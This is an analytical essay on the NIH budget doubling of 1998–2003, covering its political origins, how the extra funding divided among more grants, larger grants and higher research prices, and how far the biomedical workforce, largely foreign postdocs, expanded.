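# The NIH budget doubling of 1998 to 2003 and the returns to sudden increases in research funding

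## The doubling and how to measure its effect

Between 1998 and 2003 the United States doubled the annual budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), its main funder of biomedical research, from about $14 billion to about $27 billion. Growth then almost stopped. Economists call the episode "the doubling". Surges of this size are rare in science funding (an earlier one followed the Soviet launch of Sputnik), and economists have used this one to study how much extra research a sudden funding increase produces, and how soon.

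The answer also matters to people who forecast the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Some forecasters measure past effort in calendar years and others in researcher-years (one researcher working for one year). If a field doubles its staff, those who use researcher-years count each calendar year as two years of effort at the old staffing level. This is sensible only if the extra researchers produce close to proportionate progress.

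### How the NIH pays for research

The NIH consists of 27 institutes and centers, many of which, such as the National Cancer Institute, focus on a disease or a part of the body. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding* (2026), nearly 82% of the fiscal 2023 budget went to more than 300,000 outside researchers at over 2,500 universities, hospitals and other institutions. About 11% paid for the NIH's own laboratories.

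The standard NIH award is the R01, a multiyear grant to one scientist's laboratory. The scientist chooses the problem and submits an unsolicited proposal. A panel of outside scientists, called a study section, scores it for scientific merit. An institute's advisory council then makes the final decision, and the institute funds as many of the high-ranking proposals as its budget allows. *Taking Stock*, Sampat's review of the agency's history and the economics literature on it, traces this two-stage procedure to 1946 and describes it as still the basic template. Rejected applicants can revise their proposals in response to the reviewers and resubmit them.

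Grant applications often fail. The success rate is the number of grants awarded in a year divided by the number of applications reviewed. The most detailed economic account of the doubling is Freeman and Van Reenen's *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (2009). They report that in 1998, just before the money arrived, the success rate for R01 grants was 35% for scientists who had held NIH funding before and roughly one in five for those who had not.

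The NIH pays the grant to the scientist's university, normally in yearly instalments, and adds a sum for buildings and administration. An award made in 2000 therefore uses part of the budgets of 2001, 2002 and later years. An agency can meet these commitments and still make many new awards when its budget is growing fast, but when its budget is flat, much of the money is already promised.

The principal investigator, the scientist who holds the grant, runs the laboratory. Graduate students and postdocs do most of the hands-on work. Postdocs have doctorates and hold temporary research posts in someone else's laboratory. According to Freeman and Van Reenen, American life science departments had about one postdoc for every two tenured professors in 1987 and about three for every four in 1999. The R01 is a postdoc's usual route to an independent career, and universities often treat its renewal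 as an unwritten condition of tenure. Research grants therefore also fund training. When the NIH spends more, principal investigators look for more trainees, who look for grants of their own a few years later.

### How Congress came to double the budget

The formula of 15% a year for five years came from scientists. Early in 1993 the cancer biologist Harold Varmus and two colleagues, Michael Bishop and Marc Kirschner, wrote in *Science* urging the incoming Clinton administration to adopt it. Varmus recalled in *Biomedical Research Enters the Steady State*, a lecture he gave as NIH director, that they wanted to double the budget and bring the success rate of grant applications back to at least 30%. He was director by the end of 1993, but the increases did not follow because politicians in Washington were preoccupied with the deficit.

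Republicans revived the idea in January 1997. Senator Connie Mack, who, like his wife, had survived cancer, introduced *Senate Resolution 15* (1997), printed in the Congressional Record, which called for doubling NIH funding over five fiscal years. On the same day Senator Phil Gramm, until then known for wanting much lower federal spending, introduced a bill to double it by 2007. Each man co-sponsored the other's measure. Gramm's ten-year timetable required growth of about 7% a year, while Mack's five-year timetable required about 15%.

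President Clinton's budget request for fiscal 1998 would have raised the NIH's research funding by 2.7% (*From the Hill*, Issues in Science and Technology, 1997). The Senate voted 98 to 0 that federal investment in biomedical research should double over five years, but the vote was nonbinding, and that year's budget resolution left no room even for Clinton's smaller increase (*From the Hill*, Issues in Science and Technology, summer 1997).

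The goal of doubling the NIH budget in five years was already before the Senate in January 1997, and the Clinton administration did not request it in its budget for fiscal 1999. This does not fit well with Freeman and Van Reenen's account, in which a bipartisan coalition in Congress favored a doubling over ten years and the administration chose five, though Gramm's bill did propose ten. The chapter *Promoting Research* in the Budget of the United States Government proposed raising NIH funding to just over $20 billion by 2003, an increase of nearly 50%. The first-year increase of $1.15 billion would have been the largest ever, and Clinton featured the NIH in his State of the Union address in January 1998. Congress approved much larger increases, starting with $2.03 billion for fiscal 1999, according to CancerNetwork. For fiscal 2001, Clinton asked for 5.6% more and Congress voted for 14%,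 as Hollon reported in *NIH Budget Maintains Doubling Momentum*.

Varmus gave much of the credit for the doubling to John Porter, the Illinois Republican who chaired the House subcommittee in charge of the NIH's appropriation. In an obituary essay, *Harold Varmus reflects on the life of John Edward Porter* (2022), Varmus described how Porter recruited allies from both parties and both chambers, including Arlen Specter, Tom Harkin and David Obey, so the plan would not look like his alone. These legislators pledged increases of about 15% a year for five years, which Varmus thought broke with precedent because appropriators like to decide large sums annually. They also kept the plan free of earmarks for particular diseases or institutes. Outside Congress, universities, scientific societies and patient groups campaigned hard. Sampat (2023), in *Doubling Down*, described poll-tested messages in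 newspapers across the country, with the argument that research would cut the cost of disease and support a growing industry.

By the 2000 election there was near consensus on the doubling. George W. Bush and Al Gore both made pledges on it, according to BioCentury's *Penury to Plenty*, and the last instalment arrived under Bush in fiscal 2003. The table shows the budget for each year, using Congressional Research Service figures. Each fiscal year begins in October of the previous calendar year.

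| Fiscal year | Budget, billions of dollars | Change on the year before | Budget in constant 2024 dollars, billions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 13.7 | 7.3% | 29.9 |
| 1999 | 15.6 | 14.3% | 33.1 |
| 2000 | 17.8 | 14.1% | 36.5 |
| 2001 | 20.5 | 14.7% | 40.5 |
| 2002 | 23.3 | 14.0% | 44.6 |
| 2003 | 27.2 | 16.5% | 50.2 |

The last column uses the Biomedical Research and Development Price Index (BRDPI), which the Commerce Department compiles for the NIH. It tracks the prices of the staff, supplies and equipment that grants pay for. Freeman and Van Reenen put the real rise over the five years at 66% by this index, close to the 68% implied by the column, and at 76% by consumer prices, which rose more slowly. In the decade before the doubling, from 1987 to 1997, real funding measured by consumer prices grew by 40%, or a little over 3% a year, compared with about 12% a year during the doubling.

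Which of the two real figures to use depends on the question. Adjusting for consumer prices shows roughly what taxpayers gave up, while adjusting for the BRDPI shows what a laboratory could buy. But the BRDPI consists largely of the pay of people who work in laboratories. If the new money raised that pay, the BRDPI-adjusted figure of 66% already has part of the doubling's effect subtracted from it.

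### Dollars, researcher-years and findings

Economists usually express the return to extra funding as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that goes with a 1% change in another. If funding rises by 10% and the number of published papers rises by 3%, the elasticity of papers with respect to funding is 0.3. An elasticity of 1 would mean that papers keep pace with money. For changes as large as the doubling the usual formula takes logarithms,

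elasticity = ln(output after ÷ output before) ÷ ln(funding after ÷ funding before),

and here the choice of price index begins to bite. Had output risen by 20% over the period (an invented number), the elasticity would be 0.36 with funding deflated by the BRDPI, 0.32 with consumer prices, and 0.27 with no correction for inflation at all.

A further difficulty is that "research" can mean the money spent, the work done or the findings. Dollars are the easiest to count. Researcher-years are a crude measure of the work, because they count a first-year graduate student the same as a veteran. Findings matter most but can't be counted directly, so economists use papers, citations, patents and new drugs instead. Sampat warned in *Taking Stock* that such measures are incomplete, because a new drug does not necessarily improve health and many improvements in health don't involve a drug patent.

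These quantities can come apart at two places. Extra dollars may fail to become extra researcher-years, because the same people are now better paid or have better equipment. And extra researcher-years may fail to become extra findings, because the added people are less able, or duplicate each other's work, or take up questions that were lower on the list for good reason. If money works only through the number of researchers, the elasticities multiply:

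(findings per dollar) = (researcher-years per dollar) × (findings per researcher-year),

where each bracket stands for an elasticity. Take the 0.3 from before. It could arise because 10% more money brings 5% more researcher-years (0.5), which in turn bring 3% more findings (0.6). It could also arise because researcher-years grow in full proportion to money (1.0) and the new people add little (0.3). A study that compares only budgets with papers cannot tell these cases apart. For a legislator that may not matter much. For someone who forecasts in researcher-years it matters a great deal, since the first factor drops out of the forecast and only the second remains.

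The short-run elasticity is the response within a few years, before universities can train new researchers and build new laboratories. Freeman and Van Reenen gave the standard reason to expect it to be low. If the supply of scientists is nearly fixed at first, extra funding raises wages, and the higher wages draw more talent into the field only later. An American doctorate in biology usually takes five years or more, so a student attracted by the boom in 1999 would have finished after it ended. Recruiting from abroad is quicker. Findings then appear after a further delay, because experiments take time and journals take more time to publish the results.

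In biomedicine, the response to funding is usually presumed to grow with time because research depends so heavily on trained people. The long-run elasticity may not be higher in every field, however. A funder that rejects most applicants already has decent proposals from people with laboratories, and an initial increase in money could get that work started fairly quickly. Over decades, the easier questions may run out. An elasticity is therefore hard to use without its time span.

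### The missing comparison

Measuring the effect of the doubling requires knowing what would have happened if the NIH budget had kept growing at 3% a year, which no one can observe. Even a perfect count of every American biomedical finding from 1990 to 2010 would not solve this problem. Freeman and Van Reenen acknowledged it in their own work, and Sampat repeated the point in *Doubling Down* fourteen years later.

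A simple before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of the doubling. Output was already growing before 1998, so some of any later increase would have happened anyway. Scientists also published a preliminary map of the human genome in 2000 and the full sequence in April 2003 (National Library of Medicine, *Basic Science and Congressional Politics*), which could have sped up research at any level of funding. The timing of the increase may itself have depended on the state of the science. Mack told the Senate that the country was on the verge of discovering many cures. If he was right, research was about to speed up regardless, and a before-and-after comparison overstates the effect of the money. The size of the increase, however, came from a politically appealing round number rather than an estimate of what laboratories could use, which makes the doubling somewhat more like an experiment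 than most budget decisions. But the five-year pledge was public, so some universities may have started to hire and build before Congress appropriated the money.

No one can observe the United States without the doubling, so researchers need a comparison group. They could use scientists in other countries, but many foreign postdocs moved to American laboratories during the boom, so the doubling changed that group too. They could also compare fields within the NIH, because its institutes' budgets grew at different rates. In fiscal 2003 the appropriation of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases rose by 57% and that of the National Cancer Institute by 10%, according to the NIH's *History of Congressional Appropriations, Fiscal Years 2000–2009*. But governments have reasons for favoring one disease over another, and drug companies may respond to the same reasons, so a field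 that gains public money may also be gaining private money and talent that the public money did not attract.

The cleanest comparisons are between individual applicants. A scientist whose proposal scored just above the funding line probably differs little from one whose proposal scored just below it, so the difference in their later output is a fair estimate of what a grant does for the person who wins it. It is a poor estimate of what doubling the whole budget does, because it misses effects that winners and losers share. If many more grants drive up postdocs' wages, for example, both groups have to pay them, and comparing the two won't reveal the effect of the increase.

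## Where the money went: more grants, larger grants and higher prices

During the doubling, the extra money paid partly for more grants, partly for larger grants, and partly for the same work at higher prices. NIH records allow a rough estimate of each share, and therefore of how much of the new money could have paid for additional researcher-years.

### Splitting the growth

According to NIH totals reprinted in an appendix by Freeman and Van Reenen, the number of research grants the agency funded rose 37%, from 33,703 in fiscal 1998 to 46,081 in fiscal 2003. The amount it awarded rose 96%, from $11.2 billion to $21.9 billion, so the average award grew 43%, from about $332,000 to about $475,000.

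These totals appear to count every grant the NIH paid in a given year, including instalments of grants awarded in earlier years. New commitments grew faster. According to *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* (Hur, Ghaffarzadegan and Hawley, 2015), the NIH made an average of 7,080 awards a year between 1995 and 1998 and 10,393 in 2003, an increase of 47%, and the average grant grew by 23% after inflation. The total number of grants changes more slowly because it includes each award until it expires. It was still rising in 2004, when it reached 47,464, although the budget had almost stopped growing.

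Spending equals the number of awards multiplied by their average cost, and the average cost can rise because prices rise or because each award buys more. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into a sum:

ln(spending ratio) = ln(awards ratio) + ln(price ratio) + ln(real size ratio),

where each ratio is the 2003 value divided by the 1998 value. The left side comes to 0.67. The growth in the number of awards contributes 0.31, or 47% of it. The other 53% is growth in the cost of an award, which still needs dividing between prices and real size.

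The budget figures in the previous section and the yearly figures in the Congressional Research Service's *Brief History of NIH Funding* (2013) both imply that the BRDPI rose by about 18% between 1998 and 2003. That price rise, 0.17 in logarithms, accounts for a quarter of the growth in spending. The remaining 28% of the growth came from awards that were larger in real terms, with the average award in 2003 buying about 21% more than the average award in 1998.

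Two other sets of figures lead to much the same result. The first is a narrower column of award amounts in Freeman and Van Reenen's appendix. These amounts rose from $9.8 billion to $18.5 billion and may match the count of grants better. The second is from *National Institutes of Health research project grant inflation 1998 to 2021* (2023), in which three NIH officials, Lauer, Wang and Roychowdhury, used the agency's internal files on research project grants, the most common type of award. The number of these grants rose from 26,882 in 1998 to 35,513 in 2003, and their average cost rose from about $530,000 to about $610,000 in 2021 dollars. The table gives the split for each set and for R01 grants, for which Freeman and Van Reenen's figures start in 1997. Shares may not add to 100% because of rounding.

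| Grants | Years | Growth in spending | Share from more awards | Share from higher prices | Share from larger awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All research grants, total amount | 1998–2003 | 96% | 47% | 25% | 28% |
| All research grants, narrower amount | 1998–2003 | 88% | 49% | 26% | 24% |
| Research project grants | 1998–2003 | 80% | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| New R01 awards | 1997–2003 | 107% | 36% | 28% | 36% |
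| R01 renewals | 1997–2003 | 49% | 22% | 51% | 28% |

The R01 rows differ from the rest. The NIH made 3,476 new R01 awards in 1997 and 4,526 in 2003, and their average value rose from $217,348 to $345,426. A new award funds a new project, though many of the winners already held other grants. The BRDPI rose by 22% over those six years, so the average new award grew by about 30% in real terms. Renewals of existing projects grew less. Their number rose from 2,624 to 2,858 and their average value from $261,662 to $357,103, and half of the extra money spent on them only covered higher prices. The average new award was worth 17% less than the average renewal in 1997 and 3% less in 2003.

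If the NIH had held the real size of new R01 awards at the 1997 level, the money it spent on them in 2003 would have paid for about 5,900 awards. Freeman and Van Reenen noted that the agency instead kept the success rate for new projects near 25%, a level it considered right for the quality of the proposals. The number of awards therefore grew roughly in step with the number of applications, and the rest of the money could go toward making each award larger.

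### What made grants larger

A larger grant does not necessarily mean that a typical laboratory received more money for the same kind of project. Lauer and colleagues compared the NIH to a car-rental firm that buys ten ordinary sedans one year and ten luxury sedans the next. The firm spends more even though no model's price has risen. The NIH similarly changed the mix of grants it funded during the doubling. The number of research project grants costing more than $5 million (in 2021 dollars) rose from 38 to 102. The share of grants that answered a call from the agency, rather than starting with a scientist's own idea, rose from 19% to 27%, and the share that studied only human participants rose from 26% to 30%.

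Lauer and colleagues trained a machine-learning model to see how much such changes mattered. It predicted a grant's cost from its type, its subjects, the kind of institution that received it, and the year. The year added little to the prediction, so they concluded that changes in the mix of grants largely explain changes in real cost. But the model covers 1998 to 2021, when real costs rose, fell and then leveled off, so it is weak evidence about the five years of the doubling.

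Their own tables suggest that ordinary grants got larger too. The average of the logarithm of cost, which a few giant projects hardly affect, rose by the equivalent of about 15%, as much as the plain average did. Among R01s and similar awards, the cost rose from about $530,000 to $600,000 in 2021 dollars. The share of small and exploratory awards also rose, from 5% to 11%, which pulled the overall average down.

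### How far prices rose

The Biomedical Research and Development Price Index (BRDPI) weights each item's price by the item's share of NIH spending. In principle, its annual change is the budget increase needed to keep research activity at the previous year's level. If the index is right, about three-quarters of the growth in grant spending bought more staff time, animals, chemicals and machines, and the other quarter went to higher prices.

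Most of that price rise would have happened anyway, since consumer prices rose by about 12% over the same five years. Freeman and Van Reenen put the budget's real growth at 76% using consumer prices and 66% using the BRDPI, which means research prices rose 6% more than consumer prices. Measured in logarithms, that difference took up about a tenth of the growth in the budget's general purchasing power, and the other nine-tenths went to additional research inputs.

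Even the 6% probably overstates how much the doubling raised prices. The Congressional Research Service figures imply that research prices rose by 3.0% a year between 1994 and 1998 and by 3.4% a year during the doubling, a difference of less than 2% over five years. After budget growth stopped, prices rose faster still, by 3.7% in 2004, 3.9% in 2005 and 4.6% in 2006. General inflation also picked up in those years, and universities may adjust pay with a delay, but the timing doesn't suggest that the boom caused a price spike.

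Lauer and colleagues also give a general reason, taken from the economist William Baumol, for research to become relatively more expensive over time. Playing a Beethoven string quartet takes as many musicians and as many minutes as it did in 1826. Productivity and pay have risen enormously elsewhere, so musicians' pay has to rise too, or they will take other jobs. Research similarly relies on skilled labor, so its price would tend to rise faster than consumer prices even without a surge in funding.

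Still, the BRDPI is an imperfect measure of scarcity because it partly reflects what the government has decided to pay. It rose faster than the economy-wide price index until 2012 and has moved in line with it since. Lauer and colleagues attributed the change mainly to a lower cap on the salary that a grant may pay a senior scientist. The supply of senior scientists presumably did not increase that year. If universities pay the part of a salary above the cap, a rise in market pay may not affect the index at all.

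The NIH sets a national stipend scale for postdocs on its fellowships and training grants, and after 1998 these stipends rose much faster than the BRDPI. A new postdoc received $20,292 in 1996, $21,000 in fiscal 1998 and $26,256 in fiscal 1999, a 25% rise from the year before. Smaglik's *Postdocs Get a Pay Raise, but Other Issues Remain* described this as a correction after years of stagnant stipends. NIH's *National Research Service Award (NRSA) Stipend Increase* applied the new scale only to awards made with fiscal 1999 funds, and let universities add to it from non-federal money. In 2001 the NIH pledged further increases of 10% to 12%, according to The Scientist's *Postdocs budget blues*. The entry-level stipend had reached $36,996 by 2006, when the NIH froze it. This was 76% more than in 1998, while the BRDPI had risen by about a third.

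The fast-growing budget probably made these raises easier to afford, and they added to the funder's costs as any other price increase would. But the raises can be explained without a shortage of postdocs, so they are not evidence that laboratories were bidding against each other for a fixed number of people.

### Faculty salaries and new buildings

Some of the money counted as "larger awards" in the split may have bought no additional research. Suppose a university pays 70% of a professor's $100,000 salary and a grant pays the other 30%. If the university persuades the NIH to pay 60%, the grant grows by $30,000, but the professor works the same hours. The professor's salary has not changed, so the BRDPI does not rise and the extra $30,000 is counted as real growth.

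Universities had good reasons to do this. Bourne (2013), in *The writing on the wall*, explained the rules on overhead, the part of a grant meant for buildings and administration. A university can claim overhead on a salary paid by a grant, because that salary counts as a direct cost of research, but not on a salary it pays from its own funds. It can also recover part of the cost of new laboratories through overhead. With a fixed sum of its own to spend, a university therefore does better to put the money into a building and let grants pay the scientists who work there.

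Bourne, a pharmacologist at the University of California, San Francisco, whose research the NIH had funded for almost four decades, wrote that medical schools and research institutes routinely charged much of their investigators' pay to grants. As a first step, he proposed a limit of 90% of salary, which suggests that some institutions were charging more than that. *Five suggestions for substantial NIH reforms*, an essay by a Brandeis University biologist, described universities using the overhead rules to add faculty and buildings at the NIH's expense. Jaffe, in *Double research funding?*, listed expanding old laboratories and building new ones among the natural responses to the doubling.

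These accounts explain incentives but do not total what universities spent. Overhead payments are easier to estimate. Lauer and colleagues put average overhead at about $170,000 per research project grant in 1998 and $190,000 in 2003, in 2021 dollars. Multiplying these averages by the number of grants gives about $4.6 billion and $6.7 billion, an increase of roughly half. Overhead stayed at a little under a third of the cost of a grant, so it did not crowd out the research that grants paid for. However, the figures cover administration as well as buildings, and they exclude construction that universities funded with gifts, loans or state money.

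Some of the money may also have gone to hiring. Levitt (2010), in *Careers of an elite cohort of U.S. basic life science postdoctoral fellows*, linked the doubling to a 48% increase in the number of medical school faculty with PhDs between 1993 and a peak in 2004, or 3.6% a year. That period starts five years before the doubling, so the new money cannot explain all of the increase. Freeman and Van Reenen reported that the number of senior faculty in the life sciences as a whole grew by 13% during the doubling. Medical schools may have expanded faster than other employers because they relied more on grants to pay salaries, though the two figures cover different years and different kinds of post.

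### When the supply of researchers is limited

Price indexes can show how much research costs rose, but predicting the effects of another funding surge requires knowing how much the supply of researchers grows when pay rises. Economists measure this with the elasticity of labor supply, ε, the percentage increase in labor supplied when pay rises by 1%.

Take the simplest case, in which all spending is salary. If L is the amount of research labor and w is the wage, spending is S = wL. With a constant elasticity, supply is L = Aw^ε, where A is a constant. The wage needed to attract L is then w = (L/A)^(1/ε), and putting this into the expression for spending gives

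S = A^(−1/ε) × L^((1+ε)/ε).

Taking logarithms and rearranging, a 1% increase in spending buys ε/(1+ε)% more labor. The remaining 1/(1+ε)% goes into higher pay.

The next table shows the results for three values of ε. The last two columns apply the formula to the budget's 76% rise after consumer-price inflation, because the BRDPI figure is already adjusted for any rise in pay.

| ε | Extra labor from 1% more spending | Rise in pay from 1% more spending | Extra labor from 76% more spending | Rise in pay from 76% more spending |
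|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.17% | 0.83% | 10% | 60% |
| 1 | 0.50% | 0.50% | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 0.75% | 0.25% | 53% | 15% |

When the elasticity of labor supply (ε) is 0.2, pay has to rise by 5% to attract 1% more labor. Most of the extra spending goes to researchers already at work, who also receive the higher rate. A large increase in a research budget could therefore, in principle, produce very little additional research.

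The model is simplified, since laboratories also buy equipment and supplies, whose prices respond less to demand, but it can help interpret the BRDPI. If research prices rose 6% relative to consumer prices while spending rose 76%, the formula implies an ε of about 9, a very high elasticity.

That figure describes the supply of labor to the NIH, though. The supply of scientists to the country can be much less elastic, because the NIH can hire people away from other employers. Suppose that NIH-funded laboratories employ half of all biomedical scientists, that ε for the whole profession is only 0.2, and that other employers cut their scientific staff by 1.25% for each 1% rise in pay. (*Are Graduate Students Rational?* (Blume-Kohout and Clack, 2013) estimates the last number.) The supply to NIH laboratories then has an elasticity of 1.65. A 10% increase in the laboratories' spending would get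 them about 6% more labor and raise pay by about 4%. But the total number of working biomedical scientists would rise by less than 1%, and about three-quarters of the people the laboratories gained would have come from other employers.

For the NIH's own output this may not matter. For anyone counting a whole field's researcher-years it does, and the BRDPI cannot detect it.

### Goolsbee's estimate and the Sputnik comparison

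The best-known evidence that research funding raises researchers' pay came out just as the doubling began. *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee 1998) notes that most spending on research and development (R&D) goes to salaries. It uses the Current Population Survey, a large American household survey, to relate the pay of scientists and engineers to government R&D spending. Pay rose significantly when the government spent more, especially in occupations close to defense, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, a journalist's account of the paper, adds that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, whose work had little to do with defense, did not get the same raises. This supports Goolsbee's conclusion, because a general boom in demand for technical workers would have raised pay in all these fields.

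Goolsbee concluded that the usual studies may overstate the effects of R&D policy by 30% to 50% because they count higher pay as more research. He also argued that government spending reduces private research. For example, a computer manufacturer with no federal contracts has to match the pay of electrical engineers on federal projects, so it can afford fewer of them.

Under the formula above, an analyst who assumes that labor grows in proportion to spending overstates the growth in labor by a factor of 1 + 1/ε. An overstatement of 50% corresponds to an ε of 2, and one of 30% to an ε of 3.3. Goolsbee called the supply of R&D workers "quite inelastic", which would normally mean an ε well below 1 and, in the formula, an overstatement of more than 100%. His figures are probably lower because the government is only one source of demand for scientists, so a 10% increase in its spending raises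 total demand by less than 10%. If his correction applied to the doubling, between two-thirds and three-quarters of the measured effect would remain.

Goolsbee's finding may not fully apply to the NIH doubling. His strongest results come from defense occupations, and defense laboratories often hire only American citizens, while biomedical laboratories recruit worldwide. Freeman and Van Reenen compared the doubling with the Sputnik-era surge, when federal R&D spending rose hugely between 1956 and 1962. The supply of scientists was then mostly domestic, and salaries rose a great deal, which drew more American students into science, but those students became available only later. By the time of the doubling, laboratories could hire postdocs who had already earned doctorates abroad, so Freeman and Van Reenen expected a modern surge to raise the number of researchers more and their pay less.

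They made this argument in a note and did not estimate ε. Elsewhere in the paper they cited Goolsbee for the possibility that the doubling had raised wages in the short run. The argument is much stronger for postdocs than for the senior scientists who run laboratories, since a university can't fill a senior post as quickly with someone from abroad. The argument is consistent with the BRDPI, which rose only a little faster than before.

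### Later tests of the effect on pay

Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, tested whether public research money crowds out private research. Using data on industries in several rich countries and on French firms, they studied changes in R&D funding predicted by defense spending, which depends less on how promising an industry's research is. The abstract, quoted in The National Interest's *Note to Trump*, reports that a 10% increase in government-funded R&D led to 4.3% more privately funded R&D. From data on pay and employment, they concluded that firms had taken on more research staff and were not just paying the same people more.

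This is hard to reconcile with crowding out as Goolsbee described it, at least for private firms over the periods in Moretti and colleagues' data. But a country or an industry can draw researchers from elsewhere, and they did not study a sudden doubling of one agency's budget. Their work is also not wholly independent of the argument about foreign postdocs, because Van Reenen was an author of both papers.

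Blume-Kohout and Clack provide the closest test for biomedicine. They combined several national surveys to build yearly series of pay and employment in nine biomedical occupations, including biochemists, microbiologists, laboratory technicians and university biology teachers. They compared pay in these occupations with pay in other jobs open to people with bachelor's degrees in biology or chemistry. Relative pay and employment both rose during the doubling, as expected when demand jumps and supply is neither fixed nor perfectly elastic.

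It is harder to tell how much of the adjustment was in pay. Between 1999 and 2010, the average biomedical salary was $74,667 in 2010 dollars, with a year-to-year standard deviation of about 5% of that average. Employment averaged about 281,000, with a standard deviation of about 21%, so it varied far more than pay. But twelve years is long enough for a wave of new graduates to arrive, and drug companies were also hiring, so the comparison is weak evidence of what happened in the first two or three years of the surge.

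Blume-Kohout and Clack also estimated demand for biomedical scientists. If the number employed stayed the same, a 10% increase in NIH spending relative to the size of the economy would raise their relative pay by about 7%. At that rate, a 50% increase would raise it by about a third. Nothing in the BRDPI suggests a jump of that size during the doubling, which is some evidence that the workforce expanded to absorb the money. The estimate comes from only seven annual observations, all from after the doubling, and applying it to 1998 assumes the market worked the same way during the boom.

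They also give a supply elasticity of about 3.4, but it should not go into the formula as a short-run ε. It measures the percentage increase in students starting graduate school when scientists' pay rises by 1%, and new students are years away from running experiments independently. The estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error of 1.6, and is based on only eight annual observations.

Payroll records showing who worked on each grant and what they earned would be better evidence, but Lauer and colleagues wrote that the NIH has no comprehensive information of this kind, partly because universities differ in how they use grants to pay salaries. On the existing evidence, NIH-funded laboratories were able to buy much more labor during the doubling, and biomedical pay probably rose several percent more than other prices, far less than the 60% rise that an ε of 0.2 would imply. Prices alone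 can't show how many of the additional people were new to research and how many had changed employers or countries.

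## The wait for trained researchers

Scientists drawn in by the doubling would not finish training until after it ended. In the meantime, a laboratory that wanted more staff could employ students, keep its postdocs longer, or hire scientists who had trained elsewhere. Laboratories seem to have done all three, and hiring from abroad shows up most clearly in the data.

### How long training takes

Estimates of the length of an American biomedical doctorate run from a little over five years to about seven. Blume-Kohout and Clack put the median above five years and use six in their calculations. A table in the National Research Council's *Research Training in the Biomedical, Behavioral, and Clinical Research Sciences* (2011) shows the time to degree falling from about seven years to about 6.6. Part of the gap may arise because some statistics count from college graduation and others count only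 years enrolled.

About 70% of new biomedical PhDs take a postdoc. According to Hur and colleagues, most people stay in these posts for three years or more, but nobody has a reliable average. The surveys that follow scientists' careers leave out people with foreign doctorates, who hold a large share of the posts.

The National Research Council's *Bridges to Independence* (2005) gives a median age of 29 at the doctorate. In 2002, PhD holders were on average 38 when they joined a medical school's faculty and 42 when they won their first independent NIH grant. The table applies these figures to a student who started graduate school in 1999 at 23. The quick path assumes a five-year doctorate, a three-year postdoc and a four-year wait for the grant, the shortest wait in the council's range of four to seven years.

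| Step | Quick path | At the ages above |
|---|---|---|
| Starts doctorate | 1999 | 1999 |
| Finishes doctorate | 2004 | 2005 |
| First faculty post | 2007 | 2014 |
| First R01 grant | 2011 | 2018 |

Even on the quick path, the student finishes the doctorate a year after the last big budget increase. The ages in the right-hand column are only a rough guide, because they come from people who trained earlier and who got a faculty post and a grant, which most postdocs do not.

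The wait for student labor is much shorter, and professors with new grants took on more graduate students. Blume-Kohout and Clack cite earlier work in which research assistantships grew roughly in proportion to universities' life science funding. Hur and colleagues report that admissions to biomedical doctoral programs rose by 23% in five years. A count of researcher-years that ignores experience would therefore show little of the long delay in adding experienced scientists.

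### Postdocs from abroad

The table shows how much laboratories relied on postdocs from abroad. Its counts come from Science and Engineering Indicators' *Postdocs at U.S. universities, by field and citizenship status* (2006), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) compiled from a survey of university departments. "American" here includes permanent residents, and "foreign" means people on temporary visas.

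| Postdocs | 1993 | 1998 | 2003 | Change, 1993–1998 | Change, 1998–2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological sciences, American | 6,924 | 7,684 | 7,763 | 11% | 1% |
| Biological sciences, foreign | 6,854 | 8,077 | 10,806 | 18% | 34% |
| Medical and other life sciences, American | 5,092 | 6,744 | 6,177 | 32% | −8% |
| Medical and other life sciences, foreign | 4,565 | 5,466 | 6,930 | 20% | 27% |
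| Total | 23,435 | 27,971 | 31,676 | 19% | 13% |

In the biological sciences, foreign researchers made up 97% of the increase in postdocs during the doubling. By 2000, the number of foreign postdocs had already risen by about 1,600, while the number of American postdocs had fallen by about 600.

A postdoc on a temporary visa may still have an American doctorate. Freeman and Van Reenen estimated that about half of the foreign-born postdocs had trained outside the United States. People trained abroad may account for a larger share of the growth. The NSF's Survey of Doctorate Recipients covers only people with American doctorates. The number of life science postdocs in that survey fell from 11,700 in 1999 to 10,000 in 2003 (Science and Engineering Indicators, *S&E doctorate holders employed in academia, by type of position*, 2008), while the departments' count of all postdocs kept rising. If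 both counts are right, scientists with foreign doctorates account for the whole increase. But the survey is a sample, and its figure rose to 12,900 by 2006, so the earlier drop may be partly noise. Garrison, Stith and Gerbi, in *Foreign postdocs* (2005), also attributed the recent growth to postdocs from abroad. Visa holders still made up 56% of postdocs in American science in 2023, according to *Postdoctoral Appointees* (2025), a fact sheet from FASEB, a federation of biology societies.

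Immigration gave American laboratories additional researcher-years almost at once. The world gained fewer, because many of these scientists would have done research at home.

The bottom row of the table shows that the total number of postdocs in these fields grew more slowly during the doubling than in the five years before it. The number in all other fields combined, from engineering to psychology, rose by 24% during the doubling without a similar budget increase. So the growth in biomedical postdocs is not by itself evidence of a hiring boom, though there was a clearer change in who held those positions.

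### How many more professors and principal investigators

Freeman and Van Reenen reported that the number of postdocs in the biological sciences grew by 18% during the doubling. The NSF later revised its 2003 count slightly, to 18,615 (*S&E postdoctoral fellows, by field and sex*, 2007), but the increase is still 18%.

The faculty figure covers a longer period. It matches the rise from 38,300 associate and full professors in 1997 to 43,400 in 2003 in the table that Freeman and Van Reenen cite. The survey took place in odd-numbered years, so it has no count for 1998. If the 1998 number is estimated as the midpoint between 1997 and 1999, growth over the five years was about 10%.

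They also wrote that the number of principal investigators "barely changed", which is hard to reconcile with the growth in faculty. The main source listed under their chart is a survey of graduate students and postdocs, an unlikely source for a count of principal investigators. Their appendix shows that the number of scientists who won an R01 or similar grant each year rose 17%, from 5,905 in 1998 to 6,923 in 2003. The average for 1999 to 2003 was 18% above the average for the previous five years. These figures count winners in a given year, and the number of scientists holding a grant at any one time may have grown more slowly if the same people won more often. Still, the number of principal investigators probably rose by roughly a tenth or more.

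Only 175 of the 1,018 additional winners in 2003 had not held NIH funding before.

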